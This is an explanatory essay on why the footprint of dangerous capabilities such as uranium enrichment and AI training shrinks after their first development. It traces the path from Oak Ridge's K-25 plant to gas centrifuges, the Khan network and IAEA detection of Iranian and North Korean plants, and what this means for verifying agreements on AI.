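# Why the physical footprint of dangerous capabilities shrinks after first development

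## What a physical footprint is and why repeating a breakthrough takes less

The wartime plant that enriched uranium for the American atomic bomb programme at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres under one roof. R. Scott Kemp of MIT writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that by the 1960s a newer kind of enrichment plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria.

The first group to develop a dangerous capability often needs a vast plant, a large staff or a great deal of computing, but groups that repeat the achievement years later may need much less. Governments now worry most about this happening with DNA synthesis and artificial intelligence (AI). Smaller footprints matter for arms control and for proposed agreements to limit AI, because governments monitor each other partly by looking for sites that are large, expensive and use a lot of electricity.

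The *physical footprint* of an activity is the buildings, power, equipment, staff and money it needs and outsiders might observe. *Verification* is checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. The *verification window* is the period in which a prohibited activity still needs a footprint large enough for inspectors to find.

The timing of detection matters as well as the size of the footprint. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, cannot physically stop a government from misusing one. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the agency's safeguards as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors try to notice a violation early enough for other governments to act, so even a large site is of little use to them if they find it only after it has served its purpose.

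### Why inspectors look for large things

A Cold War episode shows how much an analyst can learn from scale alone. In 1958 the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* printed a photograph of the control room that directed electricity around the Urals, where the Soviet Union had several secret atomic sites. Censors had taped over the names and meters on the wall diagram. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on nuclear intelligence at the CIA, tells the story in *The Decryption of a Picture*. His colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power supply, wanted to know how much electricity the atomic sites used, because a plant's output of bomb material is proportional to the power it uses.

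Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station on the diagram by how its transmission lines connected. He then worked outward, checking each line and substation against about a hundred references in Soviet newspapers and technical journals, the accounts of returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. In April 1959 he estimated the power supply to one enrichment plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what Oak Ridge used. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July. His estimate was about 10 percent too high.

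Covering a label was easy for the censors, but they could hardly hide a hundred miles of power line, and the Soviet electricity industry kept publishing proud accounts of its growth. In a second article, the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls hoping for similar evidence from aerial photographs of a plant, which might reveal its use of electricity and cooling water, its size and layout, and any new construction. Oak Ridge would have been hard to miss because its main building, K-25, was once the largest in the world, according to the Department of Energy's *New Oak Ridge Center Opens, Bringing Footprint of Massive K-25 Into Focus* (2025).

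Even so, the work was slow and indirect. Reeves spent about five months on his photograph, and he measured power and inferred uranium output from it. The inference held because the plant used gaseous diffusion, the process of the first large enrichment plants, which consumes enormous amounts of electricity. It fails for a process that needs far less power. Gas centrifuges replaced diffusion, and Wood and colleagues point out that a centrifuge plant draws so little electricity that inspectors have much less to find.

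### The activities in question

*Uranium enrichment* raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, for use in reactor fuel or weapons. *DNA synthesis* means making DNA with a chosen sequence from chemical ingredients. *Training* an AI model means adjusting it, through a huge number of calculations, until it captures the patterns in a large body of data. *Model weights* are the numbers that result from training, and they are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. *Inference* means running a trained model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, and the computing used in a training run, or *compute*, is usually measured by the total number of FLOPs.

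Training at the largest scale has an obvious footprint, in data centres full of specialized chips. A file of weights has almost none.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

A claim that a technology is "getting cheaper" can refer to either of two costs. The cost of a *fixed capability* is what it costs to repeat something already done, and the *frontier cost* is what it costs to do the most advanced work of the day. The first can fall while the second rises, as has happened in AI.

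Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set this out in a short formal model. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The state of the chip market, *H*, determines how many operations that money buys, and the state of the algorithms, *A*, determines how well a model performs after that many operations. Performance is then

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)).

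Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year. Pilz and his co-authors call this the *performance effect*. Reaching the same *p* therefore takes a smaller *i* each year, which they call the *access effect*. In their example, training a program to label photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

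Spending at the frontier, by contrast, has risen. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. A developer now needs hundreds of millions of dollars to build a leading system from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Leading companies choose to spend more, though nothing in the model requires it, because more compute, on top of better chips and algorithms, keeps them ahead.

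A capability that is dangerous at a certain level of performance generally stays dangerous after the leading developers have moved on to something stronger, so their lead doesn't show who can do harm. A government that watches only the biggest projects will see each new danger when it first appears but will gradually lose sight of the old ones. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many poorer groups can reproduce a new capability a "critical period", and they urge governments to use it to prepare defences. The leaders' stronger models might help, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, though Heim and Pilz doubt this would work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

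The critical period and the verification window can end at different times. If a project is small enough to escape notice but still costs more than most groups can afford, the window has closed but the critical period continues.

The simple model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms, but Pilz and colleagues doubt this. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, and such secrecy should slow the access effect. Some first achievements also never had much of a footprint. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a search for giant training runs would have missed it even when it was first developed.

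Comparing enrichment plants requires similar care. Oak Ridge was larger than Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant partly because it supplied a great power, whereas Kemp's plant would supply material for one weapon a year.

### An older worry

Some people worry that the cost of a very destructive capability could fall to almost nothing. Bertrand Russell arguably voiced an early form of this worry in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bombings of Japan, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) focused on physical footprint. He wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass harm within reach of small groups because these technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials".

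In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or some shade of gray, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would not have prevented this, because other physicists would have found the same method, and neither would a ban on the materials, because they are everywhere.

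Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would choose destruction even if it greatly harmed them. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

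Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that was easy to make from the day it was invented, and he considers it lucky that the real one was hard. That luck may not last, since Kemp argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help. A state can still do far more than a lone individual, so this falls well short of what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But it does suggest that a technology can become more dangerous after its invention. One of Bostrom's proposals would deliberately keep a footprint large by having governments leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

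### Four possible reasons for the fall

One explanation is that the first developer makes mistakes that later ones can avoid. A baker who invents a new kind of bread may throw away thirty loaves, while a reader who follows the recipe bakes one. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* records that the United States also built a plant at Oak Ridge called S-50, which separated isotopes by a different and much less efficient method, and tore it down after the war. Later programmes could skip building such a plant. The first developer also may not know whether the goal is achievable. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", but after 1945 every government knew that a bomb was possible.

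*A better process can also replace the original one.* An LED lamp gives the same light as a filament bulb for a fraction of the electricity, and centrifuges likewise enrich uranium with far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. In AI, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

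The process can also stay the same while *general tools become cheaper*. Somebody who wanted to make a short film in 1960 had to find a camera, a laboratory and an editing bench. Today most people carry the equivalent in a pocket, having bought it for other reasons. Kemp relies heavily on this explanation for enrichment. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the engineering and manufacturing tools a centrifuge programme needs were state of the art in the 1950s, and that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks knowing how to run a research programme is still hard, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that struggled with it. Some of that difficulty comes from the need for *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by practice and from one another, which neither written instructions nor cheap tools provide.

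Finally, *later developers may reuse what the first one made*. A student can photocopy a dictionary that took scholars decades to compile, without learning any lexicography. Model weights can also be copied. When a company publishes them, other groups can use the model without paying to train it, and a thief who steals unpublished weights avoids the same expense. The company cannot recall the copies. The best models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

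These explanations can all be true at once. The cost of the photograph-labelling program, for example, fell from $1,000 to $5 through a mix of cheaper chips and better algorithms. But each explanation implies a different pattern over time. If mistakes accounted for most of the original footprint, it should drop sharply between the first success and the next, then level off. A new process should produce a sudden drop for those who adopt it. Cheaper general tools should produce a slow decline, even among groups using an old design. Reuse should cut the footprint to almost nothing for whoever obtains the product and leave it unchanged for everyone else.

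The difference matters because a government that misreads the cause will choose the wrong control. Guarding a model's weights does not stop others from using a better algorithm to train their own, and restricting the export of special parts achieves little once ordinary workshops can make them. Enrichment, DNA synthesis and AI models are test cases for the four explanations, and enrichment has the longest record.

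## Uranium enrichment from Oak Ridge to the gas centrifuge

Construction of K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, began in June 1943, before engineers had finished designing it. Gaseous diffusion pushes a uranium gas through porous barriers. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so the plant had to repeat the step thousands of times, pumping the gas each time, which took a lot of space and electricity. According to the Department of Energy, the plant was completed in early 1945 and cost $500 million, roughly $6.5 billion at 2014 prices.

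Some of that expense came from being first. Nobody had built a demonstration plant between the laboratory experiments and the full-size version, and the K-25 Atomic History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* repeats an old description of K-25 as "the world's largest pilot plant". The engineers put up a four-storey building to purify the incoming uranium but never used it, because the suppliers' material was already pure enough. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* explains that the plant had its own power station, which could supply several kinds of current because the engineers did not yet know which kind the machinery would need. Happy Valley, a settlement for the workers, grew to 15,000 people, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

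### How big K-25 was

Published figures for the plant's area disagree, mostly because some measure the ground the building covered and others measure its total floor space. The building covered 44 acres, or about 1.9 million square feet, so the round figure of two million that often appears beside the acreage must be ground area too. Its four storeys had more than five million square feet of floor in total. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Oak Ridge K-25 Building Site, Tennessee* gives 1,640,000 square feet of "floor space", which is less than the building's ground area. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *Cold War Expansion* ranks a later building, K-33, above K-25 because it had 2.8 million square feet of floor, but K-33 was larger only if its two floors are compared with K-25's ground area.

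Workforce counts also vary. Kemp and the Department of Energy both give 12,000, while the K-25 Atomic History Center puts peak employment at just over 25,000 in May 1945. The larger number probably includes construction workers, who by then had started on a second diffusion building, K-27.

Electricity use is the measure that matters most to a distant observer, and the one that people have exaggerated most. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the district, wrote in his autobiography that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Cameron Reed checked this against government statistics and found that all the Oak Ridge plants together averaged about 269 megawatts in August 1945, the peak month of the war, or 0.9 percent of national generation. He suspects that Nichols meant the share of the regional supplier's capacity. Most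 of the power went to Y-12, a neighbouring plant that separated isotopes electromagnetically, rather than to K-25.

Reed's total of 269 megawatts also casts doubt on Kemp's claim that K-25 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit by 1945. Even if K-25 had used all of it, Detroit would have been using only about 90 megawatts, which seems too little for a city with about 1.6 million people and war factories. K-25 was still a huge consumer of electricity, since its own power station was rated at 238 megawatts, compared with 132 for the nearby Norris Dam.

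Experience from K-25 helped only a little with later buildings. K-27, whose designers could copy part of K-25, cost about $59 million and covered just over eight acres, making it roughly a third cheaper per acre. This comparison is crude because the $500 million figure for K-25 may include more than the building. Three more diffusion buildings followed by 1954, and engineers made them more efficient as they learned. But the government wanted more uranium, so the site's power use grew. Charles Reeves of the CIA put the Soviet plant's 1,000 megawatts at half of what Oak Ridge used, which implies about 2,000 megawatts for Oak Ridge by 1959, more than seven times the wartime peak.

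Kemp compares K-25 with a cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant that would have needed far less space, labor, power and money. He writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built it in the 1960s, and that a single diesel generator could have run it. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Its output would have been much smaller than K-25's, but the change of process still accounts for most of the difference.

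### The method that the Manhattan Project dropped

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning the gas, much as a cream separator spins milk to separate the cream. The Americans tried this method first, although its later adoption might suggest that it needed newer technology.

Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia was studying centrifuges for separating isotopes as early as 1940. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), an essay on Kemp's centrifuge history *The End of Manhattan*, the centrifuge received nearly four times as much money in 1941 as gaseous diffusion, which nobody had yet tried on uranium. But Beams's trial machines kept breaking down in long runs. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, needed a method he could rely on before the war ended, and the project abandoned the centrifuge in 1944.

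Wellerstein points out that the project funded several enrichment methods at once but usually gave each one to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist, despite its reputation for having tried everything. If that scientist took the wrong approach, nobody else was working on the same problem. Once diffusion had succeeded, the Americans had little reason to look for what Beams had missed.

Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for Nazi Germany, continued that work at the University of Bonn. The Soviet Union also put captured scientists to work on centrifuges, including Max Steenbeck and an Austrian, Gernot Zippe. The CIA heard about the Soviet work from a returned prisoner named Kaiblinger, apparently a skilled machinist, who had worked at an institute in a former sanatorium on the Black Sea. He had seen little progress, and he quoted a German colleague who thought the centrifuge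 would never be used industrially. By the time the CIA wrote this up in June 1955, Zippe and his colleagues had largely solved the problems that had defeated Beams. Kaiblinger's account appears in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge of American nuclear weapons and nuclear power, brought him to Washington for a briefing the next year. In 1958 it hired him to reproduce his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, where Beams had been working on centrifuges for uranium enrichment since 1940.

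Kemp found that Zippe's group needed nothing that was unavailable to Beams. The group's improvements were a few pieces of clever engineering that all predated the Manhattan Project, and most were inventions from around 1900. On this view, the wartime centrifuge failed because its designers never developed it fully, and a far smaller way to enrich uranium was available to the Americans while they were building K-25.

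Wellerstein calls this "a pretty bold conclusion", and it needs a qualification. An enrichment plant has to run many centrifuges together, so one working machine does not show that a plant would work. As late as February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, which operated Oak Ridge for the AEC, knew of nobody who had run even two together. Zippe's group also took until the early 1950s to find its answers, and Groves needed a method that would work during the war. Even if Kemp is right about the centrifuge, Groves may well have been right to choose diffusion.

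Kemp's account is still unsettling for anyone trying to judge a new technology by its first appearance. K-25 covered 44 acres, but it was built in a hurry and used only one method. An observer in 1945 had no way to tell whether enriching uranium required that much space.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission learned in 1960

In February 1960 Union Carbide gave the AEC a secret study of how other countries might use centrifuges to make bombs. The company concluded that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. Such a plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a gaseous diffusion plant. It would fit in a modest building that outsiders would struggle to find, especially in an industrial country. The same month, AEC official Algie Wells told the State Department that 20 to 30 countries had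 the necessary skills, in addition to those already at work.

The AEC's staff also compared centrifuges with the other way to obtain bomb material, making plutonium in a reactor. Reactors were proven, but they required more labour and more specialized equipment, and they were hard to hide. The staff judged the centrifuge slightly more attractive to a country that wanted a bomb.

Union Carbide's analysts sorted countries into three classes by their level of industry and estimated how long each would take. They revised the figures in 1964. The National Security Archive gives both sets:

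| Class of country, with examples from 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

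Nearly all the estimates grew, though Union Carbide had four more years of experience to draw on. The reason is unclear because censors removed much of the 1964 study before its release. Perhaps the analysts had found the work harder than they had expected. They still thought concealment "should present no problem".

By the estimates in the last two columns, some technical knowledge of what the Americans had done would save an industrial country roughly three years and an intermediate one roughly two. These estimates imply that keeping the knowledge secret could delay most countries but stop only the least industrial.

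Later in 1960, the AEC went beyond paper studies and paid Union Carbide to test how serious the risk was by developing centrifuges itself. AEC staff had proposed a development programme costing $2 million a year, but the commission seems to have chosen something smaller. A team of at most 15 people started from the Soviet design that Zippe had brought over. Within 15 months they had mastered the machine, learned to make every part, and run a group of centrifuges together, which nobody was known to have done as of February 1960.

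This is the closest thing to an experiment in the early history of enrichment, and it strongly supports the view that the centrifuge needed few people. It does not show that a poor, isolated country could have done as well, because the team worked for the company that ran Oak Ridge, had American industry around it, and benefited from Zippe's years of trial and error. The team also stopped well short of building a production plant.

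### What four megawatts would have hidden

Reeves used a magazine photograph to work out the power supply of the Soviet plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, in the Urals. The CIA already knew the plant was there but had no measure of its output, and many of Reeves's superiors doubted that he could provide one. Other CIA analysts were trying to measure it by estimating how much electricity the region generated, subtracting what its towns and ordinary factories would use, and attributing the remainder to the atomic plants.

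Lowenhaupt's account shows that a large consumer of electricity left many separate traces. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of power in the Urals mentioned a new 102-mile high-voltage line that supposedly ran from a power station in the north to the city of Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk instead. In a second copy of the photograph, cropped slightly less tightly, he found signs of a substation there that the first copy had left out. He also worked out that up to 100 megawatts was going to a closed site near Nizhnyaya Tura whose purpose the CIA did not know. U-2 photographs later showed that the site made and stored nuclear weapons.

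Reeves's estimate for Verkh Neyvinsk had a margin of error of 150 megawatts in either direction, enough power to run more than thirty of the small centrifuge plants that Union Carbide described ten months later. Nobody would have built a 102-mile power line for one of those plants. The analysts who worked by subtraction would have missed it too, because they could not have distinguished an extra four megawatts from the power used by the region's ordinary factories.

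### An attempt to keep the centrifuge secret

A foreign government might be able to hide a centrifuge plant, but the Americans could try to stop it from learning how to build one. They had already tried this once, more or less by instinct. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges from Groth, and openly asked the Allied occupation authorities to let a German firm sell it three machines. The machines would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb, but the State Department had the sale blocked as "contrary to U.S. interests", according to Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*.

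By 1960 the occupation was over, and the AEC believed that West Germany had the most advanced centrifuge programme in the world. The West Germans and the Dutch wanted to make their own reactor fuel instead of depending on American supplies, and neither kept the research secret. American secrecy would achieve little while their research remained open, so in July 1960 AEC officials travelled to West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to propose that all four governments classify their latest work.

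Hardly anyone expected secrecy to succeed completely. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, pointed out that an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge by itself, but he thought secrecy was "worth trying". British experts argued that enough was already public for someone to build inefficient machines that would still produce bomb material. The West German government worried that secret nuclear research might look like a breach of its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

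It therefore insisted on confidential talks, and was angry when the details reached a trade publication, *Nucleonics Today*. More leaks followed in October, and the story made the front page of the *New York Times*. The attempt at secrecy had drawn the world's attention to the centrifuge's value. The West Germans still announced that they would classify the work, and the Dutch did the same early in 1961. Officials later called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement".

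The United States tightly restricted access to centrifuge information. Burr cites an AEC report showing that 495 people were cleared to see it in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But the restrictions came late. Zippe's work in Virginia had been unclassified, and Wellerstein observes that foreigners working outside the United States had made the important advances.

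### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, defeated the agreement less than 15 years after it took effect. In the mid-1970s he stole centrifuge plans from the Dutch plant of Urenco, the enrichment consortium formed by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The 1964 study had placed Pakistan in its lowest class, among the countries that could not develop centrifuges alone. Using the stolen plans, Pakistan built a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies tried to stop or slow the programme, but the National Security Archive calls the effort half-hearted, because Cold War aims took priority. Khan's organization later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya.

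Burr stresses that Pakistan needed a covert purchasing network as well as stolen plans, because it had to obtain equipment that had both civilian and military uses. Historians still disagree about whether Khan's help gave Iran a meaningful head start. Libya's experience is more telling, since it had centrifuge parts but never managed to make a weapon. It gave the parts up when it renounced its weapons programmes, and a photograph on the Belfer Center's page for Kemp's talk *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* shows them after their shipment to Oak Ridge. Copying saved Khan's customers much research, but they still had to find staff, buy equipment and run a difficult project. A file of model weights, by contrast, works as soon as someone has a computer able to run it.

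Most countries that built centrifuges did not steal the technology, although Khan's fame can give the impression that it spread mainly through theft. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, cites Kemp's 2014 article as showing that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment plants built them without outside help. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), the article counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". By either count, perfect security at Urenco would not have affected most of these programmes.

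Kemp holds that the centrifuge was feasible in the 1940s but that technology remained a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s. These claims are compatible because they concern different countries. The United States had the workshops and engineers to build a centrifuge during the war but failed to find the right design. Many other countries could not have built one even with the design, until ordinary manufacturing improved. The plant could shrink from 44 acres to the size of a cafeteria because the process was better, and so many governments could eventually build the smaller plant because general tools became cheaper. Kemp concludes that export controls are still useful against high-performance machines but cannot be the main means of preventing proliferation.

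## Finding enrichment plants that can be hidden

Tracing the electricity supply, as Reeves did in the Urals, does not work for centrifuge plants. Large ones still cover a lot of ground and give off heat. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes that heat probably revealed a secret North Korean plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. But heat and floor area are useful mainly when an analyst already has some reason to watch a building. Inspectors have had to rely more on the uranium itself, the equipment a programme must buy, and people who know about the programme.

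### What inspectors use instead

In the oldest method, a government with a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear plants and uranium, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material and compare it with the records. They check the most dangerous material most often. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) within one month.

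Inspectors can use bookkeeping to catch a government taking uranium from a declared plant, but it is little help in finding an undeclared plant that runs on undeclared uranium. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors while the government worked on enrichment in buildings they did not see. They learned how much they had missed only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, which a government can add to its safeguards agreement. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where the government has declared no nuclear material. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, later resumed, and stopped again in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that Iran has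 no undeclared nuclear material or activities until Iran applies the protocol.

Inspectors also wipe cloths over floors and equipment. A laboratory looks for specks of uranium on the cloths and measures the share of uranium-235 in each speck. In 2003, samples from Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, contained highly enriched uranium, although Iran said it had made none. Iran blamed contaminated second-hand parts from abroad. When the agency later examined parts from Pakistan, most of the results supported that explanation.

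Other samples led to a much longer dispute. Inspectors found uranium traces at several places Iran had never declared, and the agency has been investigating them since 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, 2025). By May 2025 it had concluded that Iran once carried out undeclared nuclear work at four locations. It had no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Sampling is thus very good at proving what happened in a building years ago, but less useful for timely detection, because inspectors first need a reason to visit.

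That reason often comes from purchasing. Khan's customers used the same centrifuge parts, so an order for those parts became a warning sign. Montgomery reports that American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. By 2003 they had penetrated his network well enough to track a shipment from the factory to the ship where they intercepted it.

North Korea ordered aluminium tubes with dimensions that pointed to centrifuges, and Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained its programme if they had handled this clue better. Samples of the tubes that North Korea later gave the United States had highly enriched uranium on them. Such purchases can also mislead. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American government presented Iraq's orders of aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rocket motors.

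### How Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon came to light

Three enrichment plants show how these methods have worked in practice.

| Plant | Building began | Became public | Who revealed it | Condition at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian exile group | Under construction |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | The American, British and French governments | Under construction |
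| Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | North Korea itself | Complete, and running by North Korea's account |

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, gave the correct location of the Natanz site at a press conference in Washington but described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. Where the group got its information is still disputed. In December 2002, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used satellite photographs to identify the site as a centrifuge plant. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003.

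Iran had broken no rule by not reporting the construction. Its arrangement with the agency required design information only 180 days before a new plant was due to receive nuclear material, so a government could legally build most of a plant in secret. Iran then accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires governments to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it.

In 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the old rule, and it later used this to defend not having told the IAEA about Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule on its own. Iran wrote to the agency about the plant only four days before President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France revealed it publicly, apparently because it had learned that they knew about it.

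Western intelligence services had watched Fordow for some time before the announcement. The three governments have never published all their evidence. Iran said that work began in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA obtained commercial satellite images showing construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006. The timing may be a coincidence, but it left inspectors without the protocol's broader right of access during most of the construction.

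North Korea revealed the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, before outsiders had discovered it. In November 2010 officials there led Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and two colleagues into a building once used to make reactor fuel. Hecker saw what looked like 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts told him that work had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors, and had finished a few days before his visit. The speed of the work made Hecker and others suspect that North Korea had already run centrifuges somewhere else. The earlier site may have been Kangson, which became publicly known in 2018.

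Each of the three plants therefore stayed out of public view for one to three years. More important for arms control, neither Iranian plant had enriched any uranium when it became public, so other governments had years to respond. North Korea, by contrast, revealed a finished plant at a time of its own choosing.

Routine bookkeeping uncovered none of these plants. The IAEA became useful once somebody else had identified a site. Its inspectors could then enter, take samples and monitor it, as they did for many years at both Iranian sites. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the table omits any plants that nobody has found.

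### What inspectors have lost in Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). No inspector has seen the Isfahan plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex there, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

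The IAEA estimates that before the bombing, as of 13 June 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms. But by June 2026 the IAEA could no longer report the size, composition or whereabouts of the stock.

Iran let inspectors visit undamaged plants in the autumn of 2025, and by late February 2026 they had been to every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran kept them away from the bombed sites throughout. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. Murphy reports that inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of June, and that it was still the only place they had inspected in the quarter before the board met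 in November.

Early in 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA said it could not establish the purpose without access. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in March that he believed a significant amount of the uranium was still at Isfahan. Western governments also thought that most of the stock had survived the 2025 strikes, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. These judgments are reasonable, but much less reliable than measuring the material.

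IAEA inspectors last had access to the workshops that make and assemble Iran's centrifuges in February 2021, well before the war, so the agency cannot say how many Iran has or whether it is making more. Without a reliable total, nobody outside Iran can work out how many centrifuges survived the bombing and could be installed in a new plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* identifies a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place for Iran to rebuild. It cites the site's declared link to the enrichment programme and continuing activity there, but does not show that enrichment has resumed.

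Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the loss of access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, citing its failure to cooperate over the old uranium traces, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused any supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

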